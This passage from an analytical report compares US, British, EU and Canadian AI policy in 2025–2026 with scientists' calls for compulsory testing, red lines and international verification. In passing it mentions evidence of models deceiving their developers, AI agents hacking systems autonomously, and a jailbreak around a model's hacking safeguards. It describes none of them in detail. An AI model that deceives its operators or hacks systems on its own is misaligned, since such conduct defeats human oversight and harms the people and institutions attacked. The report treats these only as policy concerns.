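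The scientists in Shanghai wanted a body to coordinate standards and verification. Such a body might have no power to give anyone orders, so arguably they never asked for centralised control. The administration also said that it was ready to engage with other countries. But in other texts it was just as unenthusiastic about a neutral coordinator. Lutnick wanted CAISI to help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards", and one heading in the Action Plan is about countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The same officials seem unlikely to accept an organisation in which Chinese and American inspectors had equal standing.

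The timing of the Shanghai statement can't have helped. According to AI Safety in China's *World AI Conference Recap*, the scientists signed it on the sidelines of a large AI conference where China proposed its own global AI cooperation organisation. China gave few details, but an official in Washington could still easily have mistaken the scientists' coordinating body for a version of the Chinese plan.

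The verdict on red lines is less certain than the one on the coordinating body. Kratsios probably knew of the call for international red lines, since campaigners had launched it at the same General Assembly two days before he spoke. But he rejected global governance in general, and his reported words don't rule out two governments agreeing never to build a certain kind of system, which would require no global institution. The scientists asked for global red lines with an international verifier, so rejection is a fair verdict on their proposal.

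This suspicion extended to treating some other countries' AI rules as a possible threat, whereas the scientists wanted governments to write common rules. In the June 2026 memorandum, Trump told the intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting information on foreign AI technologies and on foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten American security or competitiveness.

### The administration's reasons

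Competition with China comes up most often. The Action Plan's introduction, which appears in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), describes a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The argument is that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military power. If so, a rule that slows only American developers helps Chinese ones, and the delay may do more harm than the risk the rule was meant to prevent.

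The scientists' partial answer is to ask for the same rules in both countries. But a mutual rule protects the United States only if Washington can tell whether China is complying, and the administration distrusts the international body whose job is to check. The race argument is much weaker against measures to stop terrorists and criminals, because neither country gains when a gang shuts down a hospital. This is probably a large part of why the agreements in the table cover such measures.

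The administration also worried that regulation would hurt new firms. In Paris, Vance warned that restricting AI's development would unfairly benefit companies already in the market, Reuters reported. He had reason to be suspicious, because large firms can afford lawyers and compliance departments that start-ups can't, and they sometimes ask for regulation for that reason. The London thresholds would at first apply mainly to a few rich developers, because only they can build models capable enough to reach them. As training gets cheaper, the thresholds would also apply to smaller firms, and the scientists don't discuss how to protect them.

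The Trump administration separately complained about censorship. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists removing "ideological bias" from AI among Vance's four priorities. Lutnick claimed that people had used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security". In the Action Plan, the White House called for removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's main guide to managing AI risks.

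The London statement contains no demands on any of these subjects. The administration therefore disliked much about "AI safety" that these scientists weren't asking for. Their proposals still raise some questions about free expression and privacy. They wanted developers to check the identity of people who use the most dangerous models, monitor what those people do, and keep some biological knowledge out of training data. They seem to have seen the problem, since they also asked for privacy safeguards.

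The White House complained in the Action Plan that too many efforts by international bodies had produced burdensome regulations or vague "codes of conduct" that didn't fit American values. It added that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Someone could share this distrust and still believe AI might be catastrophically dangerous.

But Kratsios also disputed the danger, calling existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. No change to a treaty's design would meet that objection. If he is right, red lines against loss of control would have drawbacks and protect against very little. The White House was less dismissive of other dangers in the Action Plan, accepting that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future".

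### From "safety" to "security"

When Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute, people disagreed about whether anything besides the name had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" on behalf of an advocacy group. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece that Harvard's Kennedy School republished, saw the new name as "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risks and towards speed and competitiveness.

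MacKenzie was right about much of the daily work. In his statement, Lutnick assigned CAISI to make voluntary testing agreements with developers and to evaluate models for national security risks. In January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) still described it as a body that tests the most advanced American and foreign models. The removal of "safety" from its name therefore changed little for scientists who wanted the government to be able to measure models' hacking or biological abilities.

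Carvao was right that the priorities had changed, as CAISI's instructions show. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control is difficult to demonstrate before it happens, so it is less likely to count, although the scientists in Shanghai would reply that they had already collected evidence of models deceiving their developers. CAISI also had to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, whereas the scientists were worried about such behaviour in any advanced system, including American ones.

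Washington also gave CAISI a diplomatic job that the scientists would not have given it, which was to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This could conflict with CAISI's role as the natural American partner for an international testing body.

Research on controlling AI continued, but with a different justification. The White House admitted in the Action Plan that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood", and saw this as an obstacle to using them in defence. It recommended a programme on interpretability (working out why a model does what it does), control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The scientists would want much of this research too, to make systems safe by design. The military has its own reasons to avoid unpredictable models, but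 it may well need the same experiments.

Trump's June 2026 memorandum uses similar language, requiring the AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which is close to the opposite of loss of control. It also orders standard methods for testing AI systems within 120 days.

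Readers interpreted the two June texts very differently. Klare saw a "more cautious, custodial stance" in them. The privacy group EPIC saw almost the reverse in its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), because the memorandum replaced a Biden-era one and told agencies to adopt AI faster. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai concluded that the administration still preferred innovation and light regulation. Judging by the wording alone, the Fudan analysis seems the most accurate. The administration had been recommending tests of frontier models since July 2025, so the June texts added procedures and deadlines to an existing position. Developers were still free to decline the tests.

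The word "control" also means something different in the memorandum from what it meant in Shanghai. The scientists feared systems that escape human control altogether, while Trump was also concerned about which humans have control. He ordered agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. This is an understandable demand for an army to make, but if a developer discovered that a model already in military use was deceiving its operators, it could not switch the model off on its own and would have to persuade the government to act.

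## What Western governments signed and refused to sign

The Trump administration could word its own orders and plans however it liked, but in international forums it, like Britain, Canada and the European Union, had to accept or refuse wording that other countries had helped to write. The officials who sign such texts have authority that the scientists lack. However, a signature on a vague text can be poor evidence of what a government thinks, and so can a refusal.

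### The Paris statement

The third summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The leaders' statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published with a list of signatories, was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Its priorities included making AI more accessible, avoiding market concentration and making the technology "sustainable for people and the planet". The leaders also reaffirmed a commitment to create two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue about governing it.

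The 2025 Paris AI summit statement gave safety one short paragraph. It commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there and promised continued work on risks to "information integrity" (roughly, misinformation). It did not mention threats to national security or the danger of losing control of AI.

Fifty-eight states signed, including Canada and China, along with the EU and the African Union's commission. Reports that 60 countries signed count the two organisations as countries. Although the text was not binding, the EU put it to a vote of its member states. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that every delegation voted to endorse it, four days before the summit opened.

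The United States and Britain refused to sign the communique, "apparently for contrary reasons", as the Law Gazette put it. The United States gave no official reason, but Vance's speech in Paris against excessive regulation suggested one. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) also mentioned reports that the Americans had objected to wording about "sustainable and inclusive AI".

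A spokesperson said that the British government "agreed with much of" the declaration but did not sign because the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little to address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Five months later, Twycross (2025), a minister in the House of Lords, gave the same two reasons in almost the same words in a letter to another peer.

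The complaint describes the text accurately, and some people who cared about AI safety disliked the statement for a similar reason. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* quotes Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, as saying it failed to build on "the safety commitments of previous summits". But Marcus's colleague Michael Birtwistle told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

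Others suspected that Britain was following the United States. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly that the government might be "trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it would help them work closely with American partners. Downing Street insisted, "This isn't about the US".

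A better reason to believe the British is that they signed other agreements in Paris. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Clark (2025) said Britain had "worked hard" to agree on the wording and failed, but had signed agreements on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effect on the workforce. If the Americans did object to the word "sustainable", the British evidently didn't share the objection.

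### Two scientific bodies

The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, named the US Department of Commerce. The Biden administration was presumably responsible for the American involvement, since Trump took office only that month.

The United States backed the first edition of the International AI Safety Report but not the second, which was published in early February 2026. Britain, China and the EU were still among the about 30 countries and international organisations that supported it. Bengio confirmed that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one.

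Nobody in the administration has explained the refusal, and the Commerce Department did not answer a journalist who asked about it. Officials may have disliked something in the report. They may also have been withdrawing from international commitments generally, since the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. The refusal therefore doesn't prove that the administration rejected the report's findings, such as those on AI-enabled hacking, which the administration treated as a serious threat in June.

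The loss was largely symbolic, because the report did not depend on American support. But Bengio said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better." Backing the report would have committed Washington to very little, since it contains no specific policy recommendations.

The administration gave much fuller reasons when it opposed the UN's scientific panel, though it had passed up an earlier chance to oppose it. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly adopted the resolution creating the panel and the dialogue on AI governance "without a vote", according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2025). A government can go along with such a text without liking it, but any member may ask for a vote. The United States evidently didn't yet think the AI panel worth asking for one, though it did ask that same morning for a vote on a resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth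 of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries. It cast the only vote against that resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the AI panel's 40 members. The United States had requested the recorded vote, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the American representative registered a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted" and called it and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid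 instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" important technologies.

This was an odd description of the panel, since the Assembly had asked it for an annual summary of evidence on AI's risks and opportunities and had given it no power to regulate. The Americans probably worried about what the panel might lead to and who would control it. They did not claim in their explanation that AI is safe, so it is better evidence of their views on the UN than on risk.

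America's allies in Europe, Asia and elsewhere voted for the panel along with Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the EU. Canada and Ukraine joined that statement, although Ukraine had abstained from the vote because it distrusted the Russian nominee. Britain's representative separately urged the panel to agree on how it would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Britain probably would not have asked for this unless it thought the reports might be useful.

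### The New Delhi declaration

Later that month the United States unexpectedly signed the declaration of the fourth summit in the Bletchley series, held in New Delhi. On 20 February Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, repeated at the summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. Common Dreams (2026), an American news site, reported that the United States would "apparently" not sign. India then delayed the text by a day to collect more signatures. When it came out on 21 February, both the United States and China had endorsed it, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

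Britain, Canada and the EU signed as well. Early reports counted 86 countries, while India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 signatories, including two international organisations. Among them are Russia, Iran, Cuba and Paraguay, the only country to side with the United States in the vote on the UN panel. A text that all these governments accepted probably contains little that any of them would find difficult.

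The declaration covers seven subjects, including science, energy efficiency, job skills and access to AI. Its signatories took note of a charter, a set of shared technical resources, a network of scientific institutions and several sets of guiding principles. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". On the dangers of AI, the signatories recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and agreed that it "remains important" to understand "potential security aspects" better.

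The wording explains why the United States could sign the New Delhi statement but not the Paris one. In Paris, governments committed to the two UN bodies and to more coordination in international governance. The New Delhi statement left out the UN bodies and promised cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty". The United States also signed a separate declaration with India, promising an approach to AI that was "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

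Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, called the summit declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". Kak thought the American signature was a bad sign, because the United States had refused to sign in Paris and was now content. This seems largely right, since the text had moved closer to American policy between Paris and New Delhi and Kratsios's position on global governance was unchanged.

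### Growth in Washington, governance in Geneva

On 25 June 2026 the administration got 34 other countries to join the United States in signing a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which resembled its own policy. They signed it at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that tries to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, told the audience that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

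The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, runs to about a page. Its signatories support "pro-innovation regulation", plan to work together on energy, minerals and chips, and want private capital to flow more easily across borders. They mention testing once, as something that start-ups and other builders should be free to do, whereas the scientists in Shanghai and London wanted to make it mandatory.

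Still, the statement is milder than some descriptions of it. It contains no promise to avoid strict rules, although MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarized the signatories as committing to "pro-growth policies over strict regulations". The statement's verbs are "aim", "plan", "seek" and "endeavor". A government could sign it and still require tests of the most capable models, provided it described the requirement as pro-innovation.

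People also confuse the statement with membership of Pax Silica, which has its own declaration. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), seven countries, including the United States and Britain, signed that declaration in December 2025, and by August 2026 it had 25 signatories, while the statement on AI opportunity had 35. The EU joined Pax Silica at the June summit. Canada had not joined, and Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* mentions its exclusion as one of the criticisms of the group. The National reported the statement's 35 signatures and then listed Pax Silica's members, which readers could easily mistake for a list of the statement's signatories. The State Department published the names, but ITIF, Brookings and The National give only the total, so the table below has question marks for Britain, the EU and Canada.

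Pax Silica has since produced more such texts. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that ten countries, including the United States and India, agreed in November 2026 to treat protecting technology supply chains as a shared endeavour.

The United States still seems fairly willing to discuss AI risk with a small group of allies when the subject is hacking or finance. A week before the Washington summit, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies that includes the United States, Britain and Canada, met in France and promised closer coordination on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. They asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).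 Helberg also spoke of danger at the Pax Silica event, meaning threats to "critical infrastructure and cyber security".

The UN dialogue that the Americans had called an overreach met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states took part. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office. She emphasised adoption, economic growth and "liberty-preserving deployment", according to Brookings. The EU's speaker, Roberto Viola, wanted a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

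The American participation, which Brookings describes as "at the working level", was not necessarily a snub, since the EU also had a senior civil servant, Viola, deliver its statement. Strickland's choice of topics is probably more informative than Strickland's rank. The meeting's four themes included safe and trustworthy AI and human oversight, so an American official who wanted to support the scientists would have had plenty of opportunity.

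The UN panel, co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in Geneva. Its members warned that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. They argued that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel's report made no policy recommendations, because the co-chairs thought these would politicise its work. The administration had therefore opposed both scientific reviews, though neither contained instructions for governments, and signed the New Delhi declaration, which did contain some promises.

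### The record side by side

The table shows where each government stood. A question mark means that its position is unconfirmed.

| Text or meeting | US | UK | EU | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Refused | Refused | Signed | Signed |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Declined to back | Backed | Backed | ? |
| Vote on the UN panel, February 2026 | Against | Apparently in favour | Welcomed the panel (has no vote) | Welcomed the panel |
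| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| AI opportunity statement, June 2026 | Signed | ? | ? | ? |
| UN dialogue in Geneva, July 2026 | Attended | Attended | Attended | Attended |

Britain has not always followed the United States. The two governments made the same choice in Paris and New Delhi, but Britain backed the safety report and apparently voted for the UN panel, while the United States did neither.

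### Inferring a position from a signature

Britain's decision to sign in New Delhi raises a problem for part of its explanation for refusing in Paris. The New Delhi declaration has a section on secure AI, which the Paris statement lacked, so it partly addressed the British complaint about security, although it doesn't mention national security either. But Britain had also complained about vague wording on global governance, and the New Delhi declaration contains even less on that subject than the Paris statement. Perhaps the governments in New Delhi weren't trying to design any global governance, so there was nothing to be unclear about. Britain, which had started the summits, may also not have wanted to refuse twice in a row, or it may have found signing easier once the Americans had decided to sign. The public record doesn't settle which of these mattered most, and Twycross wrote seven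 months before Britain signed in New Delhi.

Britain's refusal to sign in Paris is still not evidence that it had turned against AI safety, since a government can refuse to sign a text either because it wants more in it or because it wants less. On the day, a Downing Street spokesman said that the government wanted safety "baked into AI from the outset", according to LBC, and Twycross restated in the letter a plan to bring in AI legislation. These are only statements, as Vance's speech was, but they point in the opposite direction.

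Signatures are similarly ambiguous. Japan signed the New Delhi declaration, the American statement of June 2026 and the Paris statement, which the United States rejected. *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents the American statement as a shared understanding about promoting innovation and cooperation. The three signatures don't contradict each other, because none of the texts rules out what the others contain. They suggest that Japan's government likes to stay on good terms with everyone, but they would help little in predicting whether it would accept compulsory testing.

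The American vote on the UN panel is the most informative item in the table. The United States asked for the vote instead of letting the appointments pass quietly, as it had the resolution in August. It lost by 115 votes, with nearly all its allies on the other side, and it gave its reasons in public. A government wouldn't normally accept that much embarrassment over something it didn't care about. The vote is good evidence that the administration opposed a UN role in AI, even a purely scientific one, and that it disagreed on this point with Bengio, one of the 40 experts whose appointment it voted against.

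On this record, the other governments agreed somewhat with the scientists about studying AI and very little about restricting it. Britain and the EU backed the safety report, and Canada and the EU welcomed the UN panel. But the scientists' main demands in Shanghai were compulsory testing, red lines and an international body to verify them, and none of the texts in the table contains any of these. So when Canada and the EU signed in Paris and Britain refused, they weren't taking a position on those demands.

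Some of the scientists had low expectations of the summits. Before New Delhi, Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect treaties to come out of it, but that coordination between countries "can be informal" and that such events help. Afterwards, Russell told reporters that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that the most important thing was to have any at all, according to Khaleej Times. He wanted countries to turn them into "binding legal commitments". Russell was prepared to accept the New Delhi declaration as a first step towards binding rules, while the US government was prepared to accept it probably because it contained no binding rules.

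## How the US government acted in 2026

The disclaimer ruling out mandatory licensing in Trump's June order applied only to the order's section on frontier models. Ten days after he signed it, the administration used a different power to force two AI models off the market. Two weeks after that, it got OpenAI to hold back a release, and in September six companies promised to hire outside auditors. The government therefore moved closer to the scientists' positions in 2026, mainly on testing models and delaying their release, but it barely moved on laws or international verification. The scientists' statements probably had little to do with the change.

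### A testing programme and a cancelled signing

The government began by expanding its voluntary testing agreements with AI companies. Since 2024, CAISI and its predecessor had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release under these agreements. On 5 May 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined, and that it had renegotiated the two original agreements to fit the Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026). This covered much of the testing that the scientists had wanted in Shanghai, but they had wanted governments to require it.

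On 4 May The New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order to create a working group that could oversee pre-deployment testing. In the Future of Life Institute statement *White House working group on AI*, Hardin (2026) said this "could be a significant pivot" and called Anthropic's Mythos model a wake-up call. Anthropic had announced the model's hacking abilities in April.

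According to Tillipman, Trump received calls from technology leaders and from David Sacks, who had already left his post as White House AI adviser, before calling off the May signing. In public, critics of the draft mostly complained about the race with China, but some also feared that a voluntary review would turn into licensing.

Twelve days later Trump signed the milder version without a ceremony. *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, still described it as a notable departure from the administration's deregulatory approach. About a week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI kept testing models, so the government still had the evaluation capacity that the scientists had asked for in London, but outsiders could no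 longer see the results.

### Two models withdrawn and one held back

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

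The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with certain hacking tasks. Anthropic thought the flaw was narrow and complained that the government had provided no detailed written support for its position. It suggested the order might be a "misunderstanding", according to Defense Mirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). But it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided a statute set out the process.

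Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the licence requirement in a letter of 30 June, which Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. Anthropic had by then agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Users got the models back on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the relationship between Anthropic and the government afterwards as a "fragile truce".

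The Commerce Department's decision was binding and made under existing powers. It resembles one of the scientists' London proposals, which was to let governments hold back a model with dangerous hacking abilities until its developer had dealt with the danger. The scientists also wanted agreed thresholds and tests before release, whereas Commerce acted after release and published no threshold. The decision also restricted access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users, an American criminal could have kept Fable 5 while the security staff of a British hospital lost it. Commerce may have used nationality only because export law, the tool it had available, is about foreigners.

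On 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of trusted partners. The company said it was limiting the release at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. It had planned an open launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The company's explanation and the Axios report both appear in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

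OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Of all the American steps in 2026, this one looks most like the scientists' idea of early access for "validated defenders", because selected users got the model at least 12 days before everyone else. It is not public whether they used that time to fix anything.

Officials handled both cases before they had written the voluntary framework Trump had ordered. They reportedly finished it in early August and then declined to publish it. Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group, is suing for information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October, Conner still couldn't establish which models it covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The second question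 mattered to allies because the administration had, until that week, blocked American labs from giving Britain's AI institute early access to models.

### Appeals from inside the industry

On 28 July more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. According to Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026), the signatories included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the letter followed a major case of AI systems hacking autonomously.

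The letter was not binding, and the administration did not adopt its proposal in any of the steps described here. It matters because people who build the models signed it. An official could dismiss the IDAIS statements as the worries of academics, since only one of the 17 Western signatories in Shanghai had a company as their main affiliation, but would find it harder to dismiss these employees. Their request also resembles the scientists' demand for verification, because countries could hardly agree on a pace without some way to measure it.

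In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an AI slowdown. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) treated the leaders' statements as new commitments. But analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to want public favour and control over their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

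On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate to ask for mandatory, independent audits of AI models. They argued that voluntary commitments would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. The IDAIS scientists had wanted something similar since 2023. The administration's next step, however, again relied on voluntary commitments.

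### A summit and an accord

Trump hosted Xi Jinping from 23 to 25 September, the week of the UN General Assembly. That week Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted this position even with Xi's. The Trump administration also criticised AI developers for "doomerism" and for proposing "globalist governance", and argued that the United States had to outpace China. Trump's remark had no legal force, but it is good evidence of what he wanted, and it met none of the scientists' demands.

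Yet at the same summit Trump and Xi established a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026). The two leaders had first agreed in Beijing in May to hold such a dialogue, after two years without formal talks on AI risks. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

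This is Track I diplomacy, and it partly meets the scientists' request in London for the two countries to coordinate. The agreement is political, with no sign of legal obligations on either side. Al-Sayed compares the proposed channel with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow have used to exchange notifications since a 1987 agreement. Those centres work because each government knows what it is doing with its own missiles. But private companies run the most advanced AI systems, and some of the summer's hacking incidents became known only because the companies reported themselves. Washington can't warn Beijing about an incident it hasn't heard of, so the channel would work much better if American companies had to report incidents.

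On 29 September, four days after the summit, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI (which journalists later listed as SpaceX). The text is one page long, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Microsoft, which had joined the testing agreements in May, did not sign.

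The companies promised internal controls, oversight by independent board members, and outside auditors who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This last promise is about AI systems misbehaving by themselves, a risk that had worried the scientists in Shanghai but that most earlier American texts had neglected. The scientists had asked for independent audits as early as 2023, but they wanted developers to have to satisfy a regulator. Under the Accord, the companies hire the auditors.

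Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as if nothing more were needed. The text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which allows both readings. The Accord is also more consistent with Trump's remark of the previous week than it might seem, because asking companies to police themselves leaves AI more or less where it was.

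Some officials think such promises are stronger than they look. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, told Axios that outside audits and direct reports to boards have severe implications under securities law (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). He presumably means that investors could sue a company that hid a bad audit from them. This is a reasonable point about Google, Meta and Nvidia, which are publicly traded. It seems weaker for OpenAI, which has postponed its stock market listing. Securities law also protects investors more directly than it protects a hospital that an AI agent has hacked.

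### Shenzhen, Amodei's plan and the December deadlines

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said AI should stay "always under human control". Voice of America reported that Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. The scientists would welcome the principle, but their red lines also covered civilian systems, and they wanted outsiders to be able to verify compliance, which is impossible without a written agreement.

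The same month, Amodei proposed legislation for frontier labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, and give the government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Only Congress could make the plan binding. If it did, the United States would have roughly the compulsory testing the scientists had asked for.

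Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules to suit itself. Vance had made a similar argument in Paris. The charge is somewhat plausible for the paperwork in Amodei's plan, but less so for the proposed waiting period, which would at first slow down only the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

On 3 December the task force and the six companies set dates for carrying out the Accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

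- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and Kratsios attended the meeting. The Accord is still "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). There is no deadline for completing the audits, so a company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract and then wait a long time for the results.

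### How far the gap narrowed

The table covers the government's own steps and leaves out the appeals from industry.

| Step in 2026 | Who decided | Binding? | Scientists' demand it met |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, May | Commerce Department and five companies | No | Testing before and after release, but voluntary |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models, June | Commerce Department | Yes | Power to hold back a dangerous model, but without agreed thresholds |
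| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI, at the government's request | No | Early access for trusted users |
| Trump's "exactly where it is" remark, September | Trump | No | None |
| Dialogue and incident channel with China, September | Trump and Xi | Apparently not | Coordination between the two countries, in part |
| Accord, September | Trump and six companies | No | Independent audits, but voluntary |
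| Shenzhen talks, November | Trump and Xi | No | Human control, as a principle |
| Deadlines, December | Task force and six companies | No | Dates for the audits |

The gap between the scientists' proposals and US policy narrowed most on testing. Two companies had testing agreements with CAISI at the start of the year, and five did by the end. By then six companies had promised audits, and officials had shown that they would intervene in a release. The United States had no formal talks with China on AI risks at the start of the year but had a forum for them by the end. The administration did not propose an international verifier or make any of the voluntary measures a legal requirement.

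### A licence by another name

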